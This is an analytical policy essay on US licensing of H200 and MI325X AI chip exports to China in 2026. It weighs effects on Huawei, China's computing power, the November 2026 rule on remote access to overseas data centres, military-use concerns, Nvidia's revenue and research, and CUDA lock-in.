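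The smaller Chinese designers have grown while Nvidia was mostly absent. The state-owned newspaper Global Times reported that revenue at Moore Threads, one of four designers it calls China's "little dragons", rose by 147 percent in the first half of 2026 (Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026)). An economist quoted by the newspaper attributes the sector's growth to demand for inference, heavy spending by cloud companies and a shift towards domestic suppliers. Demand for inference would have increased sales even if Nvidia had been competing.

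Huawei also grew while Nvidia was selling chips in China. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, when any Chinese company could buy Nvidia's H20 without a licence. Huawei might have shipped more without that competition, but it still built a large business.

The long queue for chips in late 2026 suggests that the H200 would have taken few orders from Huawei. Prior puts Chinese demand for the H200 at 2 million. If all 600,000 in Hong Kong had entered the mainland, buyers would still have wanted another 1.4 million. Companies that expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need, so true demand may be much lower, but even half that estimate would have left 400,000 orders for other suppliers. Some customers the size of DeepSeek were already waiting more than a year for Chinese chips.

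Nvidia could reduce Huawei's revenue without taking any of its orders, by making Ascends less scarce and therefore cheaper. If large H200 sales reversed a 50 percent increase in the 950DT's price, the largest that Reuters reported, Huawei would lose about 83,000 yuan ($12,000) on each chip. Across the 320,000 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, the loss would be almost $4 billion. The real loss would be smaller, because higher memory prices account for part of the increase and H200 sales would not make memory cheaper in China. Still, lower prices are the most plausible way for American sales to hurt Huawei while its factories are running at full capacity.

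### Chip controls and equipment controls

The effect of lost revenue depends on what Huawei could do with the money. Huawei can't currently get more chips just by spending more, because export controls on equipment and memory limit what its suppliers can make.

Refusing to license finished chips therefore sends customers to Huawei, but controls on lithography machines and memory prevent Huawei from serving them. The table shows how the two kinds of control interact. It assumes that Chinese companies want 3 million H100-equivalents in a year, which is about what Chinese designers make in 2026 plus the reported demand for H200s. It also assumes that buyers take any available Nvidia chips first.

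| What Chinese factories can make (H100-equivalents) | Chinese sales without imports | Chinese sales with 600,000 H200s | Sales lost to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million (2026 estimate) | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | None |
| 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | None |
| 2.7 million | 2.7 million | 2.4 million | 300,000 |
| 4 million | 3 million | 2.4 million | 600,000 |

Nvidia begins to take sales from Chinese chipmakers only when their output passes 2.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the 2026 level. If Huawei can use only Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects it to make just about 1 million in 2028. Demand will probably have grown by then, which would raise the threshold. Selling American chips would therefore help hold back Huawei mainly if the controls on equipment and memory fail, because Huawei has few sales to lose while they work.

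China's chip output could rise quickly if it imports enough equipment. Prior quotes a warning from the Center for Technology and Statecraft about China's imports of lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML in 2024 and 2025. The centre said that if imports had continued at that pace, China's annual production could "wipe out much of the US lead". An official who believed that forecast would have a stronger reason to license H200s, but blocking the machine imports would be an obvious alternative.

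Supporters of the sales can fairly reply that factories take years to build. SMIC and CXMT are deciding now how much capacity to have in 2029, and they might build less if they expected Nvidia to compete for their customers. Some equipment also gets past the export controls, so money does buy some capacity, as Huawei's large tool purchases in 2024 showed.

This is a better argument than one about current orders, but it assumes that Chinese companies plan mainly around expected sales. Beijing is also financing the industry. Prior cites the consulting firm Deloitte's description of long-term capital and research incentives for Chinese technology companies, which would soften the effect of lost revenue. The argument also requires Huawei and its suppliers to believe that American chips will keep coming. US policy has reversed more than once since April 2025, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November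 2026, so a Chinese factory owner would be unwise to cancel an expansion because of a licence that might not last a year.

### Studies of US controls and Chinese innovation

Researchers have tried to measure how Chinese innovation responds to American restrictions, mostly with patents. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in patent applications in technologies that the United States restricted with the change in technologies it did not restrict. If patent applications in both groups would have followed parallel trends without the restrictions, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the restrictions.

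American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the restricted fields relative to other fields. Applications in China by Chinese inventors and by foreigners from other countries did not fall significantly. The restrictions thus seem to have reduced the flow of American technology into China.

Chinese companies did file fewer patents abroad, including in countries other than the United States. The study suggests that companies that had depended on the American market lost some of their incentive to innovate when that market shrank. Sacks also expects a company with fewer customers to develop its products more slowly, so the result gives his argument about Huawei some indirect support. But a company may also stop filing patents abroad because it no longer expects to sell there, even if it does just as much research as before.

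*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) examines where Chinese inventors get their scientific ideas. Citations are little help because they can be traced only in patent families that cover 1 percent of patents at China's patent office. The researchers instead used language-processing software to link all 6.7 million invention patents produced in China to scientific papers that contain the same phrases, and calculated each country's share of those phrases over time. The growing self-reliance in the title suggests that cutting China off from American science would do less damage now than in the past.

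That finding has limited relevance to Ascend production, because Huawei's engineers can know how a better chip works and still lack the machine to print it. The study also does not compare fields with and without controls, so the trend it describes could have other causes, such as China's own spending on research.

Chinese firms may also respond by changing suppliers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an analysis by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch of CSIS, which found Chinese firms "designing out" American components and "designing around" the controls. The CSIS analysts warned that this could make controls less effective in the long run and reduce the revenue that American firms spend on research. The analysis is evidence that restrictions encourage substitution, but lifting them might not reverse the process, since a company that has already paid to redesign its product has less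 reason to switch back.

None of these studies separates the effects of chip controls from those of equipment controls. This is difficult because BIS introduced both in October 2022, so comparing Chinese firms before and after that date measures the combined effect. The H20's disappearance in April 2025 changed the supply of American chips while the equipment controls stayed in place. It would be a cleaner test if Huawei had not been able to build its 2025 chips from stockpiled TSMC dies and foreign memory. Huawei's shipments that year are therefore weak evidence of how a Chinese factory responds when an American competitor leaves.

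### Chinese accounts of self-reliance

After the United States restricted overseas data centres in November 2026, Chinese commentators argued that the pressure would speed up the move to domestic chips. Huo Jianguo, a former president of a Chinese trade-policy academy, complained that Washington eases restrictions "for a while, then revokes the licenses", and said that Chinese chips could already replace some foreign ones (Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026)). Global Times has an interest in telling American readers that the controls backfire. But the unreliable supply Huo describes is a good reason for a Chinese company to prepare to do without Nvidia, even when it has a licence.

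Executives at Tencent and Alibaba sounded less optimistic, warning investors of delays and cutbacks. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said reduced access to advanced computing "sets everyone back in China." These warnings deserve more weight than the commentators' optimism, because executives gain little by telling shareholders that growth will slow.

Both accounts can be right over different periods. Wang estimates that overseas data centres supplied about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Before the restrictions, the Institute for Progress projected that this overseas capacity would grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027. Chinese designers produce only about 1.1 million in 2026, so they can't replace the lost growth soon, however strong demand is.

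Software can change faster because it requires engineers, not lithography machines. Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in China, told Global Times that Nvidia's main long-term risk is that Chinese developers will adapt their programs to domestic hardware. Once their models run reliably on it, CUDA will matter less. He expects inference to move first. In June, for example, Huawei and a branch of the state-owned operator China Mobile tested an Ascend inference system on a live telecom network, using long inputs of the kind the H200 handles well.

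Moore Threads says its software supports more than 800,000 developers, while Huawei reports 5,270 monthly active developers. The two figures probably measure different things, since Moore Threads could be counting everyone who has ever registered. Neither figure measures how many programmers have stopped using CUDA.

Training will be harder to move to different hardware, because a lab has to adapt its software and the way data travels between thousands of chips. Chen thinks the H20s and H200s already in China can sustain companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. The companies will have difficulty when they need larger clusters for their next flagship models.

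Licensed H200s would be most likely to slow Chinese progress in chips by letting labs that had enough of them postpone getting Huawei's Ascend chips to train a large model. Huawei would then miss the experience of fixing whatever went wrong. The delay would be limited if the same labs still had to use Ascends for inference, as Beijing wants. DeepSeek had permission to buy H200s in January 2026, yet in April it released a model that it had designed partly with Ascend in mind.

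## How much computing power licensed exports would add

An H200 that lets a Chinese lab delay moving to Ascend also gives the lab computing power it can use immediately. In December 2025, just after Trump announced the sales, McGuire estimated what China would gain if Nvidia sold it 3 million H200s in 2026. BIS later approved far fewer, and Nvidia sold fewer than that. But in November 2026 Chinese companies began to lose access to rented chips abroad, which makes each licensed chip worth more to them.

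### Three million H200s

McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s would be about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026. That share was a reasonable assumption, because Nvidia had earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. The scenario adds another 4.5 million H200s in 2027.

To avoid overstating the effect, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make many more chips than most analysts expected: 2 million in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half Ascend 950s, and 4 million 950s in 2027. Those chips would provide as much computing power as 1.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The H200s alone would add the equivalent of 3 million H100s in 2026, nearly as much as Huawei would make in both years together. McGuire concluded that China would acquire more computing power in 2026 than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

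Epoch AI later forecast that if Huawei were limited to Chinese memory, its output would not reach 3 million H100-equivalents before 2029, which suggests an even longer wait.

The number of H200s in the scenario is doubtful. Under the volume cap in the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), 3 million H200s for China would require 6 million for American customers. McGuire's own production figures imply that Nvidia made about 2.25 million AI chips in 2024 and 900,000 of the Hopper generation in 2025. Even if all of those had been H200s for American customers, Nvidia could have sent China only about 1.6 million. To reach 3 million, it would have had to sell Americans millions more of an ageing chip in 2026.

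Demand was not the obstacle. Companies applied to sell China more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, slightly more than McGuire had assumed.

### The licences and the deliveries

By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 chips, of which at least 300,000 were AMD's. An MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the rule's ceiling, so it is worth 1.32 H100-equivalents. The licences then add up as follows:

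- 580,000 H200s × 1.0 = 580,000
- 300,000 MI325Xs × 1.32 = 396,000
- Total = 976,000 H100-equivalents

If the roughly 308,000 chips for lesser-known buyers were all MI325Xs, the total would rise to 1.07 million H100-equivalents. Either way, the licences cover slightly more computing power than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The gap would probably be wider in actual use. If all of Huawei's chips fell as far short of their TPP as the 910C did in DeepSeek's test, its 2026 output would be worth about 660,000 H100s, and the licences would cover about one and a half times as much.

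Nvidia sold far fewer chips than BIS had approved. Its licensed sales to China over the two quarters to late October were at most $3.3 billion. That is about 120,000 H200s at $27,000 each, the price Prior used to value the inventory in Hong Kong. Some of those chips were still in Hong Kong.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip requested | at least 3.4 million | at least 3.9 times |
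| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million | 3.4 times |
| Licences approved by May 2026 | 976,000 | 1.1 times |
| H200s sold by late October | at most 120,000 | 0.14 times |
| H200s that large companies had on the mainland | 50,000–80,000 | 0.06–0.09 times |

The licensed chips would have more than doubled the computing power China gained from Huawei in 2026, while the chips Nvidia actually sold increased it by about a seventh. Opponents of the sales can cite the first figure and supporters the second. The sales figure is the better guide to what has happened so far, but the licensed figure better reflects what BIS was willing to allow. Sales fell short of it mostly because of Beijing's limits and then Nvidia's decision to stop shipping.

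### Rented and smuggled chips

Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies can use American chips without a licence by renting them in overseas data centres. According to Kok and colleagues, the Institute for Progress expected this rented computing power to reach the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026. Before the November rule, the institute projected that it would grow by the equivalent of another 1.8 million H100s in 2027, almost twice the computing power of all the chips BIS had licensed by May.

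Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. Feith cites a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. BIS's licences would add more than three times as much computing power as the low estimate, or about 60 percent as much as the high one. SemiAnalysis's later figure of 1.5 gigawatts points to a total above the median, especially if many of the chips are Blackwells, each of which is worth several H100s.

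The median was about a third of China's computing power, which implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The table adds the other main sources, for an estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies would have without licensed H200s.

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones | about 2 million |
| Output of all Chinese designers in 2026 | 1.1 million |
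| Chips rented abroad at the end of 2026 | 1 million |
| Total | about 4.1 million |

This is a crude sum that leaves out chips smuggled during 2026 and counts Chinese chips that buyers may not have installed yet. Overseas data centres provide 24 percent of the total, which is reasonably close to Sigrid Wang's estimate of about 30 percent.

The approved licences would add 24 percent to that total, and the H200s sold by October would add about 3 percent. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, the same licences would add 31 percent to their remaining computing power. A licence that BIS approved in May 2026 therefore became more valuable to its holder in November, although neither the chip nor Huawei's output had changed.

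Licensed sales might also replace some smuggling, because a company that can buy an H200 from Nvidia for $27,000 has little reason to pay a smuggler much more. But as long as Chinese companies want more chips than they can get, another buyer would probably take the smuggled chip, and the licensed sale would still add to China's total computing power.

The United States can also end Chinese access to rented chips more easily than to licensed ones. A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer, but an H200 already in a Chinese data centre keeps working even if BIS changes its policy.

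### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Renting was legal for a long time because BIS did not regard it as exporting. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside the export rules. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. A data centre outside China could therefore let a Chinese customer use a chip without a licence, even if sending the same chip to China would have required one.

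BIS closed most of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It adds that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

The new section 744.24 controls what happens to the chips, not the rental itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Computing power is significant if its combined TPP exceeds 12 million:

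12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H200s

For Nvidia's newer B300, the limit is about 222 chips. Three racks of 72 would stay below it and a fourth would exceed it.

BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A Chinese company could presumably still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. That might be enough to run models for users in different countries, but it would work poorly for training one large model, because training requires the chips to exchange results constantly.

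The requirement also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a Malaysian data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and later wants to rent a thousand of them to Alibaba, the change of use can require a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

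The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS says buyers may divert the chips, but it exempts qualifying American companies. It restores licence requirements for several other groups of countries as well. FDD reports that the Commerce Department admitted in May that suspending the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan for AI chips, had created a gap. Chinese firms had been able to buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year.

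The new threshold is much stricter than the H200 licences. BIS let Nvidia sell Tencent 75,000 H200s for use in China, almost a hundred times as many as a Malaysian data centre can rent to Tencent without a licence. If the aim is to limit China's computing power, it is odd to be so much stricter about rented chips, which the United States can cut off more easily. One possible reason is that the H200 is an older chip, while Chinese companies could rent Blackwells abroad.

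Kok and colleagues report that Tencent expects a future version of its Hunyuan model to take longer to develop because of reduced access. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. Benjamin Ho of Maybank expects new models to come out much more slowly, with delays worsening over the following months. He thinks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are in the best position because they invested early in domestic data centres. Moonshot and another start-up, MiniMax, are among the most vulnerable, since they would have to rent computing power from those rivals.

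Some of the effects were almost immediate. At least two of Nvidia's server partners stopped deliveries to customers in South-east Asia, according to Ho. Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Spent entirely on B300s at $40,000 each, the loan would buy 12,000 chips, equivalent to about 41,000 H100s. If the loan fell through, ByteDance would lose access to roughly half as much computing power at this one data centre as its licence for 75,000 H200s allows.

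BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so Chinese companies have reason to stress the harm. But the paused loan and suspended deliveries suggest that lenders and suppliers also expect the rule to work.

### What the chips could train

McGuire expected Chinese companies to use H200s mainly for training, and Beijing later told them to do so. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had split the 3 million chips equally, each would have received 750,000. A data centre holding one company's full share would have had nearly three times the computing power of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which was then the largest in operation and held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

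The licences allow Tencent 75,000 Nvidia H200s and 75,000 AMD MI325Xs, which together have about as much computing power as 174,000 H100s, or 63 percent of Colossus at that time. Tencent would find it hard to use them as one machine, because Nvidia's and AMD's chips run different software.

Cunningham's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3, about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, allows a comparison of these quantities. The table assumes that H200s run without interruption at 30 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, and that the final training run uses a fifth of the computing needed to develop the model.

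| H200s available | Final training run | All computing for development |
|---|---|---|
| 758 (the rental threshold) | 3.4 years | 17 years |
| 10,000 (what several large companies obtained) | 94 days | 15 months |
| 75,000 (the usual limit for one buyer) | 13 days | 2 months |
| 750,000 (McGuire's scenario) | just over a day | 6 days |

The last row is unrealistic because a cluster that size would waste much more of its speed. The second and third rows matter most for licensing. With 10,000 H200s, a company could train a model like K3 but would need other chips for most of the research beforehand. With 75,000, it could do both the research and the training on H200s in a few months and start on a larger model. The chips in the Hong Kong warehouses would therefore make more difference to a company like Tencent than the ones it has received.

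Licensed H200s also benefit work that never runs on them. A lab that moves its training to H200s can use its Ascend chips to serve customers, which those chips do fairly well. Conditions on how a buyer uses a licensed chip therefore do little to limit what the buyer gains from it.

### The military-use argument

Critics of the sales say some of this computing power will end up helping the Chinese military. FDD argues that even small shipments are dangerous because the military could use H200s directly to close the gap with American models. It also argues that the sales ease pressure on Chinese technology companies with ties to the defence industry, which gives China time to switch to its own chips.

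According to the law firm Kirkland (2025), BIS determined in a May 2025 policy statement that companies' use of advanced chips to train AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China. The January 2026 rule nevertheless allows sales if the exporter certifies that the buyer will not use the chips for these purposes.

Much of the public evidence concerns who the buyers are. The House committee highlighted four companies, which Inquisitr names as Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

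A place on the list is weak evidence that a company would give the army its H200s. The Pentagon can list a firm for contributing to China's defence industry, even if the military does not own or control it. BYD mostly makes cars, and Tencent runs China's most popular messaging service. FDD does not cite a case in which the Chinese military has used an H200, but outsiders would struggle to detect such use, so the lack of a known case is little reassurance.

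Another weakness of the argument about direct use is that refusing H200 licences would probably not keep a weapons laboratory from getting the chips it needs. Suppose it needs 5,000 H200-class chips. That is less than 1 percent of the median estimate of what smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, and less than 1 percent of Huawei's output in 2026. Much as Kratsios argued, the Chinese government could almost certainly find that many without American licences, though refusing the licences might make the chips more expensive.

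The number of licensed chips matters more if the military benefits indirectly. An army that uses Alibaba's models for planning or cyberattacks gains when Alibaba trains a better one, which takes tens of thousands of chips. This version of the argument is more persuasive, but it applies to almost any large Chinese AI company, whether or not the Pentagon lists it. It also implies that screening buyers will not solve the problem, since a company can follow every license condition and still develop a model the army finds useful.

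The licence condition on sharing model weights addresses part of this problem but would be hard to enforce because outsiders cannot tell from a finished model which chips trained it. Inspectors could confirm that Alibaba still has its H200s, but they would need its training and customer records to find out whether the army was benefiting from them.

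## What market share in China is worth to the United States

Licensed chip sales could benefit the United States enough to justify any computing power they add to China. Supporters expect the sales to fund research, keep developers on Nvidia's software, weaken Huawei abroad, bring income to the Treasury and give the United States something to trade for Chinese rare earths. Huang told Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

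### Revenue and research

A chip designer pays for years of engineering before it sells the first chip, so a bigger market makes it easier to afford the next design. According to McGuire, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Nvidia lost most of that business, and the April 2025 restriction on the H20 also left it with chips and purchase obligations it no longer needed. It took a $4.5 billion charge for them, more than it spent on research and development that quarter.

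If the loss had hurt research, Nvidia's accounts should show it. Nvidia reported its research spending for the nine months to October 2025, which include the write-off, and for the quarter to April 2026.

| Period | Research spending | A year earlier | Growth | Share of revenue | Share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months to October 2025 | $13.0 billion | $9.2 billion | 41% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
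| Quarter to April 2026 | $6.3 billion | $4.0 billion | 58% | 7.7% | 9.1% |

Nvidia's research spending grew, but its share of revenue fell because revenue grew even faster. In the quarter to October 2026, revenue rose 103 percent to $115.8 billion, although the company forecast no further licensed sales to China. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, about three times its total operating expenses, including research.

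Nvidia might still have spent more on research with China as a customer. If China had provided a fifth of its revenue in that quarter, as it once did, Nvidia would have taken in roughly $29 billion more. At the April rate of 7.7 percent, about $2 billion of that would have gone to research. But Nvidia could have found $2 billion by buying back fewer of its shares, so the lack of Chinese revenue is unlikely to have limited its research.

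CSIS's warning that controls reduce what American firms can spend on research may fit a less profitable chip designer better than it fits Nvidia.

### Chips for China and chips for Americans

The $29 billion figure also depends on the assumption that Nvidia could have made the extra chips. When its suppliers are fully booked, Nvidia fills a Chinese order partly by making fewer chips for other customers.

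BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Nvidia asked TSMC to make more. An Nvidia spokesperson said that licensed sales would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States", according to StratNews Global's *Nvidia rushes to meet surging Chinese demand for H200 AI chips*.

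*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), found only weak evidence that selling China the H200s already in stock would deprive American buyers. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, because customers wanted Blackwells. However, the typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so Americans still had plenty of use for the chip. Some might have bought it at the $27,000 price that Chinese companies were reportedly offered.

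New production is another matter. An H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Nvidia's more powerful B200 contains eight stacks of the same type. If memory suppliers cannot make any more, the exchange works like this:

- 100,000 H200s × 6 stacks = 600,000 stacks
- 600,000 stacks ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

IFP calculates that each H200 made for China deprives the United States of 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains, because a B200 is so much faster than an H200. This is an upper limit, since suppliers may find some extra capacity, though they had little in early 2026. The memory maker Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand, and TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could produce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* concluded that a lack of advanced logic and memory was limiting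 how fast cloud companies could expand more than a lack of money was.

Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s for China between January and early March 2026. Then, while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, it reportedly moved the production capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips for American customers. That is the best direct evidence of a trade-off between supplying China and supplying American customers, although Huang said later in March that H200 production was starting again. On IFP's assumptions, those 250,000 H200s could have displaced up to 187,500 B200s, equivalent to about 425,000 H100s, or less than 2 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. To fill orders for 2 million H200s, Nvidia would have needed to make 1.3 million new ones, which could have displaced almost a tenth of that computing power.

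If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong include some of the new ones, Americans gave up capacity for chips that nobody is using.

AMD's licences raise the same problem. BIS approved at least 300,000 MI325Xs for China, but AMD had sold only about 79,200 worldwide by late 2025, according to Epoch AI figures that IFP cites. AMD would therefore have had to build most of the licensed chips with scarce memory. The volume cap should have prevented this, since IFP estimates the cap would let AMD ship only about 30,000 chips.

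Displacement also weakens the revenue argument. At $27,000 each, 100,000 H200s bring in $2.7 billion, the same as 75,000 B200s at $36,000 each. That B200 price is not far below the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300. Selling chips already in stock can add to Nvidia's revenue, but selling newly made ones mostly replaces sales it could have made elsewhere.

China would matter more if demand fell in the rest of the world. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, quote the Chinese industry expert Xiang Ligang, who doubts that companies can keep building data centres at the current scale unless AI applications earn enough. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits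 $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts them at $390 billion by November. With that many parts on order, Nvidia would badly want another large market if demand fell. BIS could then license more sales to China, but some Chinese customers might already have moved to Huawei for good.

### How CUDA holds developers

Software would make such a move permanent. Most developers write their models in a general toolkit such as PyTorch, which breaks a model down into operations like multiplying two matrices. On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch passes each operation to a CUDA routine that Nvidia's engineers have spent years making fast. If a lab wants an operation that the standard routines lack, it writes its own routine in CUDA, and that code does not run on an Ascend chip.

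Switching from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's CANN is hardest for labs that train large models. Such a lab collects many routines written for CUDA, along with debugging tools, programs that divide work among thousands of chips, and engineers who know how it all behaves. To switch, it has to rewrite the routines, check that the results still match, and learn the new system's faults. A company that only runs a popular open model has much less to rewrite, because DeepSeek or Huawei has usually done the work already.

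In July 2025 Rhodium Group judged Nvidia's CUDA software far easier to deploy and maintain than Huawei's CANN. It also reported that Huawei was working on translation software to let models written for CUDA run on its Ascend chips. Huawei had done something similar with phones, keeping HarmonyOS compatible with Android apps until enough developers had written HarmonyOS versions, then releasing a version without Android in 2024. If the translation works well, Chinese programmers could keep writing CUDA code while their employers buy only Huawei chips, so the number of CUDA users would overstate Nvidia's hold on the market.

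Better evidence that developers are leaving CUDA would be a leading Chinese lab releasing a model with working Ascend code and no CUDA version, or a lab with enough Nvidia chips choosing Ascends for its main training run. Neither seems to have happened yet. DeepSeek's V4 ran on both Nvidia and Ascend chips on its first day, and the code it published in December runs on Nvidia's Blackwell as well as Ascend. Prices also suggest that developers still need CUDA, since they paid three times as much for an H200 server in October 2026 as a year earlier.

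So far, the leading Chinese developers are learning to use both Nvidia's and Huawei's systems. Huawei is trying to attract more developers, and in September it moved CANN, its software for programming AI chips, to community-driven open-source development so that outside programmers can improve it. If Huawei's own engineers are still making most of the improvements in a year, few outsiders will have committed to the system. Xiang expects developers to keep adapting and thinks Nvidia could face tougher competition in China even if Washington later eases its controls.

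It is less clear that H200 licences are needed to keep developers on CUDA. Chinese companies have ordered 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which also run CUDA. If Beijing lets those cards in, Chinese programmers will have plenty of new Nvidia hardware even if the US licenses no H200s. The H200 would mainly help with training, for which the RTX cards are less suitable.

Chinese labs' dependence on CUDA is also hard to use as leverage. If the United States cut off access to Nvidia's chips, the labs would suffer for a time, but they would also have a strong reason to finish moving to Huawei. The threat is somewhat weaker now because the United States has already carried it out more than once.

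### Huawei outside China

Sacks and Huang fear that once Huawei has a secure market in China, it will sell its Ascend chips abroad, much as it sold telephone networks, and bring Chinese AI models and cloud services with them.

There is little sign so far that China is exporting AI chips or that Chinese companies own and operate large AI data centres abroad. In June 2025 Kessler expected most or all Ascends to stay in China. A month earlier, a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the announcement the next day. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that there was no evidence of a Chinese company owning and operating even one data centre abroad with a large cluster of AI chips. Chinese companies do use data centres abroad, but they rent American chips there from other owners.

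The main reason is probably that Huawei has no chips to spare. If it exported a tenth of its 2026 production, foreign buyers would receive 88,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.4 percent of Nvidia's output. Under McGuire's most generous assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks. McGuire calculated that the 35,000 GB300 chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. If he used his middle estimate of 400,000 Huawei chips, the later estimate of 800,000 would reduce that share to about a quarter, which is still a large amount for one customer.

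World totals may understate Huawei's opportunity. A small country's first national AI centre might need only a few thousand chips, and local programmers would learn whatever software came with them. Huawei could supply several such centres if the Chinese government wanted it to, but this would divert chips from domestic customers, who already wait more than a year for them.

H200 sales could even help Huawei export, because a Chinese cloud company that gets enough H200s needs fewer Ascends, and Huawei could then offer those Ascends abroad. McGuire notes that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, partly because the Chinese companies could not get the chips. With a large supply of H200s at home, McGuire argues, Alibaba might be able to compete with Amazon and Microsoft in other countries for the first time.

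The United States has more direct ways to compete in those countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI packages, in which groups of companies would offer chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications together. Rhodium Group lists several measures against Huawei from the same period, including BIS guidance that using Ascend chips violates US export controls and security conditions in agreements with countries such as the Emirates.

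These policies can conflict with sales to China. Memory that Nvidia puts into H200s for China can't be used in B200s for data centres in Abu Dhabi or Jakarta. As IFP points out, the January rule's supply conditions protect only customers who will use the chips in the United States, so BIS could approve a Chinese order that delays an American project abroad. The November 2026 rule may also make it harder to sell American chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and the three other countries it singles out. Buyers in those countries who cannot get a licence have a stronger reason to turn to Huawei than buyers who only hear that Nvidia has lost customers in China.

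### What the charges raised

The US government's 15 percent share of H20 revenue would have been only about $9 million, because Nvidia earned about $60 million from H20s under the licences.

The 25 percent charge on the H200 had more to work with. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026 and less than $0.9 billion in the quarter before. If the government collected a quarter of that, it received up to about $820 million:

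- October quarter: $2.4 billion × 25% = $600 million
- July quarter: less than $0.89 billion × 25% = less than $223 million

The real figure could be higher. The charge is a duty that applies when chips enter the United States, whether or not a Chinese company later pays for them. If all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had passed through the United States and customs officials had valued them at $27,000 each, Nvidia would have owed about $4 billion. If they had used a production cost of $10,000 each, it would have owed $1.5 billion.

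The federal government spends $820 million in about an hour, so the money is a very small reason to sell the chips. But it is more than twice BIS's requested budget of $303 million, so it could matter if Congress gave it to the people who enforce the controls.

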